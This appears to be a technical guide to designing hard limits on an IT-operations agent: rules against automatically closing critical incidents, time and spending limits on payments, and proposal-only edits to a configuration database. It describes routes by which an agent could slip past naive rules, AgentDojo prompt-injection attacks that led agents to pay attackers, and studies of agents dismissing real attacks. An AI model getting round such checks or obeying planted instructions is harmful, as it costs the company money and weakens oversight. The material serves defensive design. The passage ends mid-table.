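Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so an approval button that people press without thinking would be a poor way to comply.

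With some exceptions, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This is the only situation in which the article requires two people, and it doesn't require approval of every action. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

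A system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. Brackley's agent is probably in neither group, because it repairs a wholesaler's systems and makes routine payments. If the company also used it to screen job applications, Article 14 would become relevant.

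Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for systems with a listed purpose and in August 2027 for those in regulated products. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

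## Barring automatic closure of critical incidents

Brackley's first limit bars its agent from closing P1 incidents. But other changes to a ticket can also take people off a failure too early, so a rule about closing alone leaves gaps.

### What stops when an incident ends

An incident starts as new, moves to in progress when someone takes it on, then becomes resolved and later closed. According to ServiceNow's *Incident resolution and closure* (2023), escalations stop once an incident is resolved, and the person who reported the fault can review the repair and close the incident. If they do nothing, a timer can close it. The resolved state gives people time to object before the record becomes final.

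For a P1, much of the response ends at resolution. Engineers return to other work, customers and managers stop receiving updates, and the service clock, which measures the repair against the company's promised time, stops. ServiceNow's *Incident Management properties* (2025) lists settings that can also close an incident's open tasks and communication plan when the incident closes. Reopening the incident doesn't necessarily undo this. When someone reopens an incident by email, ServiceNow creates a new incident and copies only the fields on a list.

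Wrongly closing an incident can also prevent the review that would normally follow. In ServiceNow's *major incident management process*, which covers the most serious failures, staff meet after resolution to work out how to prevent a repeat. If the agent has closed the incident as a duplicate or a false alarm, nobody has a reason to hold that meeting.

Timed closure existed long before AI agents. ServiceNow's software runs a scheduled job that closes resolved incidents after a set number of days, seven by default according to a reply on ServiceNow Community (2022). IBM's operations software closes them after about 120 seconds and has no setting to change this, according to a customer request on the IBM Ideas Portal, *Enable to configure the transition time of an Incident auto‑closure behaviour* (2026). Nobody can review a repair in two minutes, so resolving an incident in that product practically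 closes it.

ServiceNow's auto-close timer skips major incidents, according to ServiceNow's *Configure incidents to close automatically* (2026). It already did so in March 2019, according to a forum thread, ServiceNow Community's *Closing a major incident* (2019). This is a hard limit on a simple scheduled job, but it depends on the "major" label, which a manager has to grant. The timer could apparently still close a P1 that nobody had promoted to major incident.

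### Three versions of the rule

The first version is the simple check from earlier, which reads only the current priority:

```
deny:  update_incident with state "closed"
when:  the incident's current priority is 1
```

A rule against automatically closing critical incidents works only if the agent can't change their priority. Suppose card payments recover at 02:25 on Saturday. Since customers can pay again, the agent may reasonably lower the urgency of INC-2041, which makes it a P2. Its next call closes the incident, which the rule now allows. Neither call looks wrong by itself, and the agent can get past the limit without any bad intent.

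The second version therefore reads the ticket's change history:

```
deny:  update_incident with state "closed"
when:  the highest priority the incident has ever had is 1
```

A printer fault mistakenly logged as a P1 now stays under the rule permanently. Brackley can fix this by checking the priority history only from the last time an authorised person lowered the priority, ignoring reductions by the agent. When a reopened incident becomes a new record, Brackley must also copy the highest priority to it, because the new record starts with an empty history.

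Neither version helps if the agent initially gave a serious failure a priority of 3. The rule would then have to use information from outside the ticket, such as whether the CMDB lists the affected system as critical.

The first two versions also miss every route that doesn't use the state "closed".

| Change | How it can end work on a P1 |
|---|---|
| Resolving | Escalations stop, and a timer may close the incident later |
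| Marking as a duplicate | Staff turn to another incident, which may concern a different fault |
| Bulk update | One call closes forty incidents, including a P1 |
| Ending a linked record | Resolving one incident also resolves those linked to it |
| Adding a link | An open incident joins a resolved one and becomes resolved too |
| Scheduled job | A timer closes incidents that appear inactive |

Links between records can also resolve incidents, which is easy to overlook. Resolving a major incident in ServiceNow resolves all its child incidents, and one of ServiceNow's AI workflows links new incidents to major ones automatically. If the agent wrongly links Brackley's payment failure to a major incident about a slow network, a manager who resolves the network incident will also resolve the payment incident, even if payments are still failing. Microsoft's *How to Link an Active Incident to a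 Resolved Parent Incident* (2016) describes the reverse order in an older product, where linking an open incident to one already resolved automatically resolves the open incident.

Scheduled jobs can rely on weak evidence. *Incident Auto Closures*, from the security scanning company Qualys, describes a setting that closes an incident if the affected machine's last scan is too old. A machine that has crashed would also be missing from recent scans. Scheduled jobs may also run under a person's name. By default, ServiceNow's timer records the logged-in administrator as the person who made the update, so a rule that checks only for the agent's account would miss the timer's closures.

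The third version therefore checks the result of a change, whatever tool or account produced it:

```
before the ticketing system saves a change to an incident:
    if the state changes to resolved, closed or cancelled
       and the highest priority is 1, or the history is unreadable
       and no authorised person named this incident in the request:
        refuse, "Only an authorised person may end work on a P1"
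```

"Highest priority" still means the highest priority the incident has had since an authorised person last lowered it. The words "named this incident" prevent a bulk update or a change to a linked record from closing an incident that nobody named. A manager who resolves the network incident hasn't named the payment incident, so the payment incident stays open until someone looks at it.

This rule belongs in the ticketing system, because a gateway receives only the request to link two records, and the ticketing software then closes the incidents internally. Brackley should try every route in the table on a P1 in a test copy, because some software skips its usual checks during bulk imports. The rule still misses changes that stop the work without changing the incident's state, such as assigning it to a team that isn't on duty. Brackley could require a person for those changes as well.

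### What the agent may still do

An agent can do nearly all the work that leads up to closure. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built over 14 months in a university's security operations centre, the team that investigates signs of attack. The agent searched logs, identified the machines and people involved, and drafted a report, but all its tools were read-only and an analyst closed each ticket. A bad run therefore wasted an investigation without changing any records.

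Other analysts used the agent voluntarily for the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90 per cent of their closing reports, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time per ticket. This estimate is rough because it relies on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took. Still, it suggests that collecting the evidence is most of the work, and that a company loses little of the benefit by leaving the final decision to a person.

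On Saturday night, Brackley's agent can assemble a timeline, compare payments before and after the repair, draft the closing notes and recommend closure. The engineer on call then checks that customers can pay, corrects the notes and closes the incident.

### ServiceNow's wrap-up agent

ServiceNow (2025) announced an agent in March of that year that prepares the closing paperwork for security incidents and can close them. ServiceNow's *Security incident wrap up generator AI agent* (2026) describes two routes, a full one and one other. On the full route, the agent warns the user if closure will affect open response tasks or mandatory assessments, and asks for approval to continue. It then drafts an analysis of the incident, closing notes and a reason code, and the user approves or revises each before the agent closes the record.

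The agent takes the short route when the user explicitly asks to close the incident as a false positive, meaning an alarm with no real attack behind it. It fetches the record and closes it immediately, without warning about open tasks or writing an analysis.

Closing an incident by hand is stricter than either route. ServiceNow's *Security Incident Closure workflow* (2026) requires an analyst to close or cancel every response task and complete any mandatory assessment first. Madhumitha Redd, a ServiceNow employee, wrote in a post introducing the agent that going ahead with it automatically cancels open tasks and ignores mandatory assessments. A user who clicks through the warning can therefore skip a review that the company made compulsory.

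The short route is reasonable when an analyst has investigated a minor alarm and nobody has started responding to it, because there is no cause to analyse and nothing to clean up. An open response task is a reason to use the full route. For example, if a colleague has cut a laptop off from the network, cancelling the task of reconnecting it could leave its owner unable to work.

Incidents that have ever been P1 should also take the full route. An analyst who wrongly dismisses a real attack believes it is a false positive, so they would naturally choose the route with the fewest checks. Brackley's third rule would not prevent this if the analyst is authorised to close P1s, so the company would have to block the short route for those incidents separately.

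A company also has to make sure the request comes from a person. By default, the wrap-up agent has no automatic triggers and isn't available to other companies' agents, but an administrator can change both settings.

### How often agents dismiss real incidents

The most detailed study of wrong closures, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), concerns security alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded computer activity, including a staged attack, through a working monitoring system. They compared five common agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agents investigated 1,247 alerts and either dismissed each one or passed it to an analyst. Every design dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack, and the worst dismissed 70.2 per cent.

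Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that retrieved no records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour, but the agents often treated it as a sign that nothing had happened. Asking the agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

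Tsegai and colleagues then built a stricter design on the same model, in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge it. The agents can dismiss an alert only if they have positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or have searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. This design dismissed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent), but it sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other designs.

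AWS's engineers report a similar miss rate for their own agent. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 794 cases simulated from past incidents. It dismissed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9 per cent) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases. They estimate that human analysts detect 85 to 90 per cent of attacks, which would mean that people miss more than the agent does, but that estimate comes from operational records, not the same test.

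For an operator deciding whether to allow automatic closure, the share of dismissals that are wrong matters more than the share of attacks missed.

| Agent | Attack cases dismissed | Share of all dismissals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five common designs | 91 of 225 (40.4%) | about 8% |
| Tsegai and colleagues' stricter design | 7 of 225 (3.1%) | 0.7% |
| AWS's agent | 14 of 475 (2.9%) | about 6% |

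AWS's agent missed attacks about as rarely as the stricter design, but its dismissals were wrong roughly eight times as often. This is mainly because attacks made up 60 per cent of its cases and only 18 per cent of the alerts in the other test. Neither share is typical of ordinary work, so a company can't assume its own error rates would match these.

The alert study has other limits. All but five of its attack alerts came from the early stage, when an attacker scans a website for weaknesses. The attack alerts also belonged to a single attack, so an analyst who saw one might well have found the others. GPT-4.1 is old by now, and the stricter design's result shows how much depends on how a company organises its agent.

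Vendors' figures on live work are harder to interpret. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its agents' verdicts now agree with its analysts' closing reasons 92 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent. But the analysts can read the verdict before they choose a reason, and a button marked "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the notes and closes the case in one click. Some of the agreement may therefore come from analysts accepting the agent's verdict. The figure also doesn't separate missed attacks from harmless alerts that the agent took too seriously.

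For IT failures, the closest evidence comes from tests of repairs. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 faults to fix in running business applications. After each attempt, software kept traffic flowing for three minutes and restarted the affected service or repeated the fault's trigger. The best agent passed in 64.3 per cent of runs. Some repairs worked when the agent declared it had finished but failed afterwards, and closing those incidents early would do harm. The remaining 35.7 per cent isn't a rate of wrong closure, because it also includes runs in which the agent never declared a repair or changed something outside its permitted scope.

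No sound estimate exists of how often a current agent would wrongly close a real P1.

### When a check pays for itself

Brackley can still work out how low that rate would have to be. Suppose a person's check costs $20 and a wrong closure costs $100,000. If *p* is the chance that a closure is wrong, the check pays for itself when:

`p × 100,000 > 20, so p > 0.0002, or 0.02%`

The break-even error rate is 0.02 per cent, or one wrong closure in 5,000, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only half, the break-even rate doubles to 0.04 per cent, which is still far below any error rate in the table.

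Brackley would also struggle to show that its agent was good enough to skip the check. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent's true error rate is below 0.02 per cent, it would need about 15,000 closures without a mistake. A company with a dozen P1s a year will never have that many, so it makes sense to keep a person in charge of closing them.

The cost of the check should include the cost of waiting for it. If two engineers stay on a call for hours because nobody has confirmed the repair, the delay may cost $500. The break-even then rises to 0.52 per cent. An incident left open by mistake can also hide a new one, because staff or software may attach fresh alerts to it. So Brackley should alert the engineer on call as soon as the agent recommends closure.

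For low-priority alerts, the same calculation can favour automatic closure. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites counts from a real security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Even an agent that dismissed 40 per cent of those attacks would wrongly close only about four in every 100,000 alerts. If each missed attack cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about $4 per alert, so a $20 check on every alert would cost five times what it could save. If each missed attack cost $1 million, the expected loss would be about $40 per alert and the check would be worthwhile.

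Leaving every alert to people is also risky, because overloaded analysts investigate only some of their alerts and are more likely to overlook genuine incidents, as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) points out. Automatic closure of harmless alerts predates today's agents. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close, with a low reported rate of missed attacks.

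Brackley could let its agent close incidents that have never been above priority 4, and duplicates of an incident that is still open and concerns the same component. It could also require a person to review a closure whenever the agent's searches have found no records, which software can check without using the model. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests of the five common designs, this rule would have sent 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals for review, but it would also have led to 937 unnecessary reviews over 6,235 investigations.

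## Blocking financial actions outside working hours

Brackley can reopen an incident its agent closed by mistake, but it may never get back money the agent has sent. Devvret Rishi is a manager at Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing agents' changes to files and databases. Even he warned, in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo. Someone can occasionally stop a payment just after it leaves, but they have to notice it, suspect it is wrong and reach the bank in time. This takes longer at midnight, so Brackley's second limit blocks payments, refunds and credits outside 08:00 to 18:00 on working days.

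### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the orders after business hours, at the start of Bangladesh's Friday-Saturday weekend, according to The Daily Star's report on the bank's later court case. Transfers on the American system they used are often final once sent.

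The New York Fed sent Bangladesh Bank two messages dated that Thursday about "doubtful" payment instructions, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. But few staff were working at the weekend and a printer had failed, so Bangladesh Bank took two days to detect the theft. By then it was the weekend in New York too, and nobody there answered the phone. Bangladesh Bank sent its stop-payment orders on Monday, according to Financial Advisor's *Printer Error Triggered Race to Halt $1B Cyber Heist*. About $81 million had gone to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared. Another $20 million had gone to Sri Lanka but was returned because the receiving bank spotted a spelling mistake in the payee's name.

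A faulty agent's mistake on a Thursday evening could go unnoticed for as long as this theft did, even though the agent wouldn't choose the timing as the thieves did. Brackley's limit should follow the working hours of its own finance team, whatever hours its bank keeps. In this case, the New York Fed was open when the orders arrived and even had doubts about some of them, but the people who could have said the orders were false were at home in Bangladesh.

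### What counts as a financial action

A rule that covered only "payments" would miss several ways to lose money. Brackley decides on each kind of action separately.

| Action | Outside working hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a customer | Deny | The money leaves the company |
| Credit on a customer's account | Deny | The customer can spend it before morning |
| Purchase | Deny, except in an emergency | An order can commit the company before any money moves |
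| Price change | Deny | Customers can order at a wrong price all night |
| New or changed payee details | Deny at all hours; the agent may only propose them | A wrong account number diverts later payments that look correct |
| Cancelling a payment that hasn't left | Allow | The money stays in the company, and staff can send it in the morning |

Changes to payee details need the strictest treatment, even though they move no money. If the agent enters a wrong account number for a supplier at 11:00 on Tuesday, the company may pay the correct amount to the wrong account a week later, and the payment itself could pass every check.

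Because of the ban on price changes, the agent can't correct a pricing mistake at night, such as a $1,200 oven listed at $120. Brackley lets it take the product off sale instead, which stops the losses without setting a new price.

Some technical work involves a purchase. Renting a larger cloud server does, for example, but adding disk space that the company has already paid for does not. Brackley therefore labels each tool by what it can do rather than by its name, so the tool for "goodwill adjustments" is labeled "financial".

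### Writing the time rule

The resulting rule looks like this:

```
deny:     any tool labelled "financial"
unless:   the action takes effect on a working day,
          from 08:00 up to but not including 18:00,
          in the finance office's time zone
time:     from the enforcement point's own clock
calendar: from the finance department
missing:  deny if the clock has lost synchronisation
          or the calendar doesn't cover the date
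reason:   "Financial actions run 08:00 to 18:00 on working days"
```

The rule has to use a named time zone, such as New York time, because a fixed offset becomes wrong when the clocks change. New York is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter and four hours behind in summer. If an engineer in New York wrote the rule in January to allow payments from 13:00 to 23:00 UTC, it would allow them from 08:00 to 18:00 local time until March. It would then block legitimate payments between 08:00 and 09:00 local time and allow forbidden ones between 18:00 and 19:00.

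The check relies on a calendar of public holidays that someone has to renew. If the calendar ended in December 2026, the check would treat Friday, 1 January 2027 as an ordinary working day. Denying financial actions on any date after the calendar ends avoids this. The finance department should own the calendar because it knows about half-days and office closures that no public list includes.

The time must come from a clock that the agent can't set. A language model has no clock of its own and may take the time from an old ticket or a customer's message. Brackley's enforcement point uses its own server's clock, which it regularly compares with a time service. If the comparison fails, it blocks financial actions until an engineer has looked at the problem.

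### Two payments near closing time

The rule above applies when an action takes effect, but it could instead apply when the agent requests the action or when a person approves it. The choice matters when working hours end between these times. For example, Brackley requires approval for large refunds, and the agent might request one at 17:58 that a manager approves at 18:03. The agent might also queue a supplier payment at 17:00 to run at 02:00.

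| When the check applies | Refund requested 17:58, approved 18:03 | Payment queued 17:00 for 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | Allow | Allow |
| At the approval | Deny | No approval to check |
| At execution | Deny | Deny |

The limit is meant to ensure that people are at work when money leaves, so only a check at execution gives the right result in both cases. Execution here means the last moment Brackley can cancel the payment, usually when it hands the instruction to its bank. Brackley cannot control what the bank does overnight.

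The refund is denied at 18:03, even though a manager has just looked at it, because the finance team may already have gone home. The manager judged only whether the customer should get the money. The approval screen could show a warning that the refund will wait until morning. If late approvals are common, Brackley could move the hard limit to 18:15 for refunds requested before 18:00, provided that somebody in finance stays until then.

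The queued payment needs two checks. When the agent schedules it at 17:00, the enforcement point can read the planned time in the call and refuse it. At 02:00, the payment software acts without a call from the agent, so a gateway would have no call to check. The payment system must therefore check the time again before it releases any money. The second check also stops a payment due at 17:55 that is delayed behind others and would otherwise leave at 19:00.

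The rule allows the agent to queue a refund on Saturday night to run at 10:00 on Monday, because the money leaves during working hours. After the failed release, the agent could have queued refunds for the 38 customers who had paid twice, and finance staff would have had two hours on Monday to check the list. The customers would not have received their money any earlier, but nobody would have had to enter the refunds by hand.

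### Why the hours limit doesn't cap losses

If a fault makes the agent send a $500 refund every minute, the hours limit permits:

`$500 × 60 minutes × 10 hours = $300,000 a day`

The limit still helps, because without it the same fault starting at 18:00 on a Friday could cost $1.86 million by 08:00 on Monday. During the day, somebody might notice after half an hour, when the loss would be $15,000. But keeping the loss that small depends entirely on somebody noticing, and software can send refunds much faster than one a minute.

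Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, suffered a far larger loss during working hours. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes it in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had mistakenly left old code on one of eight servers. The code should have stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but engineers had moved the counter it relied on in 2005 and never retested it. On 1 August 2012, the system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares.

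Knight's staff were at work throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account and couldn't quickly tell where it came from. One attempted repair spread the fault to the other seven servers.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but no software connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The limit was in effect a policy statement, and it failed even though people were watching the account.

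In October 2011, another of Knight's systems mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded partly by restricting that system to market hours. The SEC criticised the company for preventing only a repeat of that exact error, without asking whether its controls could stop wrong orders in general.

### Limits on amount, total and payee

The loss from a repeated mistake has three factors:

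`loss = amount per payment × payments per minute × minutes until it stops`

A limit on each transaction stops a $5,000 refund that should have been $500, but it allows any number of $500 refunds. Brackley could also cap the rate, though the loss would still grow until somebody intervened. A limit on the total caps the loss, however fast the agent works and however long nobody notices. If Brackley allows $5,000 of refunds in any 24 hours, the faulty agent has to stop after ten $500 refunds, which takes about ten minutes.

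With only a total limit of $5,000, the agent could still send all of it to one wrong customer, so Brackley also limits how much each payee can receive. Payee limits can't replace the total limit, because with 300 suppliers and a limit of $2,000 each, the agent could pay out $600,000. For this reason, Dakota, a payment provider whose customers can set spending limits for agents, requires anyone who adds a payee to an agent's list to have a total limit in place.

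American regulators imposed a similar combination on automated trading before Knight's loss. The SEC's market access rule, published as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls designed to prevent orders beyond pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds apply to each customer's total and to the broker's total, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The rule also covers duplicate orders and single orders of the wrong size or price. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

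Knight's position limits for some trading groups did not count outstanding orders, so they understated what the company might soon owe. To avoid the same error, Brackley's check should reserve the money when it allows a refund and release it only if the refund fails. Otherwise, ten refunds in progress at once could each appear to fit within the last $500. The check also needs a record of these reservations that every copy of the agent shares.

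Dakota counts each scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due, so a payment due next month uses next month's budget. A rolling 24-hour total prevents the agent from spending $5,000 just before 18:00 and another $5,000 first thing the next morning, which it could do if Brackley's total reset at 08:00 each day.

Limits on totals also produce false blocks, often on the days when customers most need their money. If the 38 double charges were $240 each, Brackley would owe $9,120. The agent could refund 20 customers on Monday before the next refund would take the total over $5,000. During working hours, the verdict on that next refund should be "ask", so that a manager can check the list and release the other 18. Brackley could use a year of refund records to set the limit somewhat above the total for an ordinary busy day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings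 from the body that supervises American brokers, criticises firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their business or couldn't show that their thresholds were reasonable.

### The AgentDojo banking tests

Yu and colleagues, whose NOMOS software compiled the airline policy, also tested a payee limit. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks and hides outsiders' instructions in the material it reads. In its simulated bank, most of these instructions tell the agent to send money to an attacker. The researchers wrote a banking policy, which NOMOS turned into three rules. The most important allows a transfer only if the user has named the payee or the payee already appears in the account's history.

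| | Without rules | With three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 134 of 288 (46.5%) | 0 of 288 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed during an attack | 64.9% | 67.4% |

No payment reached the attacker's account in the 288 runs with the rules. The agent still attempted a call containing the attacker's account or password in 122 of those runs, so it hadn't become more cautious. Yu and colleagues report that the rules refused all of these calls.

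The rules' effect on ordinary work is uncertain. The success rate in runs without an attack fell by 8.3 percentage points, but the test had only 16 different tasks, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The rules blocked only three payments in those runs. One was a refund that the agent had wrongly addressed to the user's own account. The other two were legitimate payments of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the rules blocked nothing, so some of it may be chance.

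The refused bill is a familiar problem for finance departments. A genuine invoice from a new supplier and a fraudulent one both arrive with an unfamiliar account number, so the rule blocks both. Brackley has a finance employee confirm new account details with the supplier before the agent can pay. This delays the first payment but not later ones.

A rule based on the company's policy has an advantage over one based on the user's request. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, a system in which a language model writes permissions for each task. Attacks succeeded in 5.6 per cent of its runs, mostly in tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Progent then had no basis for restricting the payee. The comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who designed a rival system and could reproduce only Progent's automatic version.

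The payee rule also had a gap. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the account's history. Those payments totaled only $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. In one of those runs, the agent made four payments of $10,000 when the user had only asked it to answer a question.

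A $500 limit per transaction would have stopped all four large payments in one of these results, leaving $1,250. The eight small payments in the other averaged about $89, too little for any sensible limit to catch. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, though they haven't tested this. Brackley could do something similar by requiring an approved invoice for each supplier payment and an original charge for each refund. The check would look up both in the company's records and refuse to pay the same invoice twice.

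### Spending limits in agent payment schemes

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for purchases by AI agents on a user's behalf. According to AP2's website, work to standardise it will continue in working groups at FIDO, an industry body known for login standards. The protocol replaces general access to a payment card with a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay.

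A user who is present approves the exact purchase. If the agent will work alone, the user signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs a specific purchase under them. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the purchase against the constraints before it releases anything. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this check to run in fixed code, even if the company uses a language model for other work. The screen where the user signs can't depend on a language model either.

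AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints that closely match the limits derived above:

- an amount range for a payment
- a total budget, for mandates that the agent may use more than once
- a list of allowed payees
- a range of execution dates
- a link to the purchase that the payment is for

The last of these does what Yu and colleagues recommend by requiring each payment to belong to a particular purchase. None of them can express "08:00 to 18:00 on working days", because a single range of dates doesn't repeat. AP2 lets users define new constraints, so a company could add one for working hours, but every party that checks the mandate would have to support it.

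The specification forbids a shopping agent from presenting the same kind of advance mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This is meant to prevent the agent from approving several purchases under one permission, but the safeguard is weaker than it looks because it relies on the agent to comply. A payment company that wants a hard limit should keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

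AP2 deals with purchases, so it wouldn't cover Brackley's refunds, credits or price changes. Even for purchases, how much the mandate limits the agent depends on the figures in it. If an employee signs a budget of $50,000 to avoid being asked again, the agent could lose the full $50,000.

### Emergency purchases at night

At 02:40 on a Sunday, Brackley's order database runs out of space and customers can no longer check out. The agent asks to rent more storage for $900, but the request is denied. This could cost Brackley far more than $900 if checkout stays down until Monday.

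The best remedy is to make the decision during the day. Brackley could arrange a reserve of storage with its hosting company and have finance approve the maximum cost in advance. The agent could then draw on the reserve at night without making a new purchase. This works for needs the company can foresee, such as storage and server capacity.

For anything else, Brackley allows a temporary exception, which needs two people. The engineer on call confirms that the purchase would solve the problem, and a finance manager on a weekend rota decides whether to spend the money. Neither the agent nor the engineer can grant the exception alone. It might read:

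```
allow:         rent_storage, from the current hosting company
up to:         $1,000 in total
until:         06:00 today
confirmed by:  the engineer on call
permitted by:  the finance manager on duty
reason:        order database full since 02:40
```

At 06:00 the exception expires automatically. FINRA's findings suggest that companies often get these details wrong. Some firms' procedures didn't require approval before someone changed a threshold, didn't record the reason, or didn't ensure that a temporary change was reversed. The last fault is particularly easy to miss, because a limit that someone raised on Sunday and forgot to lower won't block anything on Monday, so nobody will complain.

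If the finance manager doesn't answer, the agent's request fails. The engineer can still buy the storage with a company card if Brackley's staff rules permit it, so a person is accountable for the purchase. Refunds and credits get no exception at night, because Brackley can pay them on the next working day.

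## Proposing changes to the configuration database

Brackley's third limit lets the agent propose edits to the configuration database but not make them. Unlike a wrong payment, which loses money immediately, a wrong edit causes damage later, when people, software and the company's other hard limits rely on the incorrect record.

### What one wrong dependency does

A CMDB informs decisions about which team receives an incident, what a change might interrupt, and which systems count as critical. ServiceNow calls each entry, such as a server or an application, a configuration item (CI). According to ServiceNow's *Associated CIs on a change request*, the software uses the main item on a change request to fill in the list of affected services. ServiceNow also has agents that help administrators set up rules for routing incidents and scoring a change's risk. The risk score determines the change's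 approval process.

Suppose the server `db-14` stores Brackley's card payments, but a mistaken edit has linked it to the reporting system. On Saturday the server's disk begins to fail.

| Decision | With the correct link | With the wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | The payments engineer on call | The reporting team, on Monday |
| Priority of the incident | 1 | 3 |
| What a restart might interrupt | Card payments | A weekly sales report |
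| Verdict when the agent asks to restart the server | Ask | Allow |
| Verdict when the agent tries to close the incident | Deny | Allow |

The last two rows show missed violations of Brackley's other limits, even though both rules ran as written. The rule on critical changes treats a server as critical if its system is unknown, which covers a missing link but not a wrong one. The mistake wouldn't show up in the log either, because both verdicts were right for the facts the check received.

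### How accurate the records are

Many CMDBs probably contain errors like this already, but good measurements are scarce. In a YouGov survey for Oomnitza, which sells software for managing IT assets, 56 per cent of companies put their CMDB's accuracy at 85 per cent or less, according to BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost due to poor IT asset data*. These are the companies' own estimates, and Oomnitza benefits from a poor result.

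Auditors found worse problems in the US National Archives' equipment inventory. NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of more than 25,000 records listed no user, over 2,500 lacked the tag that identifies the physical device, and some still listed former employees. The inventory covers hardware but not dependencies, which are probably harder to keep up to date. One practitioner interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) described the company's CMDB as at best a list of servers "with no relationships between them".

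Poor records are a reason to let an agent help. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that searched tickets, code history and staff directories for the people responsible for 100 cloud resources in one organisation. The evaluation confirmed 198 of the proposed owners and rejected 12, or about 6 per cent of the proposals it could settle. Eight of the 12 rejected owners had left the organisation or did not appear in its directories, so a simple lookup would have removed most of the errors. The researchers work for a security vendor, relied mainly on a model to judge the evidence, and had no CMDB to compare with the results. Still, the test suggests that an agent can fill many gaps but shouldn't write its answers straight into the record.

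### From proposal to edit

Early on Saturday, Brackley's agent noticed a retired server still listed under the payment service. Its proposal might look like this:

```
proposal:   318, Saturday 02:50
record:     server pay-03, version 31
field:      supports
old value:  payment service
new value:  retired equipment
fact:       no payment traffic in the last 30 days
inference:  the payment service no longer uses pay-03
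```

The software that stores the proposal reads the old value and the version number from the CMDB, which is a more trusted source than the agent. The agent supplies the new value and the evidence. Gilat and colleagues' system also separates what the records show from what the agent infers, so a reviewer can check the traffic figure and then decide whether the agent's conclusion follows from it.

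Next, automatic checks test whether the new value has the right format, whether the edit would create a duplicate, and whether a more authoritative source already controls the field. ServiceNow's *Components and process of Identification and Reconciliation* describes the company's engine for the last two checks. Identification determines whether an incoming item matches an existing record. Reconciliation lets only designated sources update a given class of record or field.

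The engine normally writes its results immediately, with no staging area for inspecting them first. But it has a dry-run function, `identifyCI()`, that reports whether it would create or update a record without doing either. Brackley can run this function on each proposal. Brackley also needs its own check for new records, because reconciliation applies only to updates.

A reviewer who knows the payment service then accepts or refuses the proposal. If the reviewer accepts it, a separate account that the agent can't use confirms that the record is still at version 31 and then applies the edit.

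The log links the proposal, its evidence, the results of the checks, the reviewer's name and the new version of the record. If someone discovers on Thursday that the edit was wrong, Brackley can search for every verdict that relied on it since Monday.

### A record that changes before approval

A proposal describes the record as it was when the agent read it, and `pay-03` may change before anyone reviews the edit.

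| Time | What happens | Record version |
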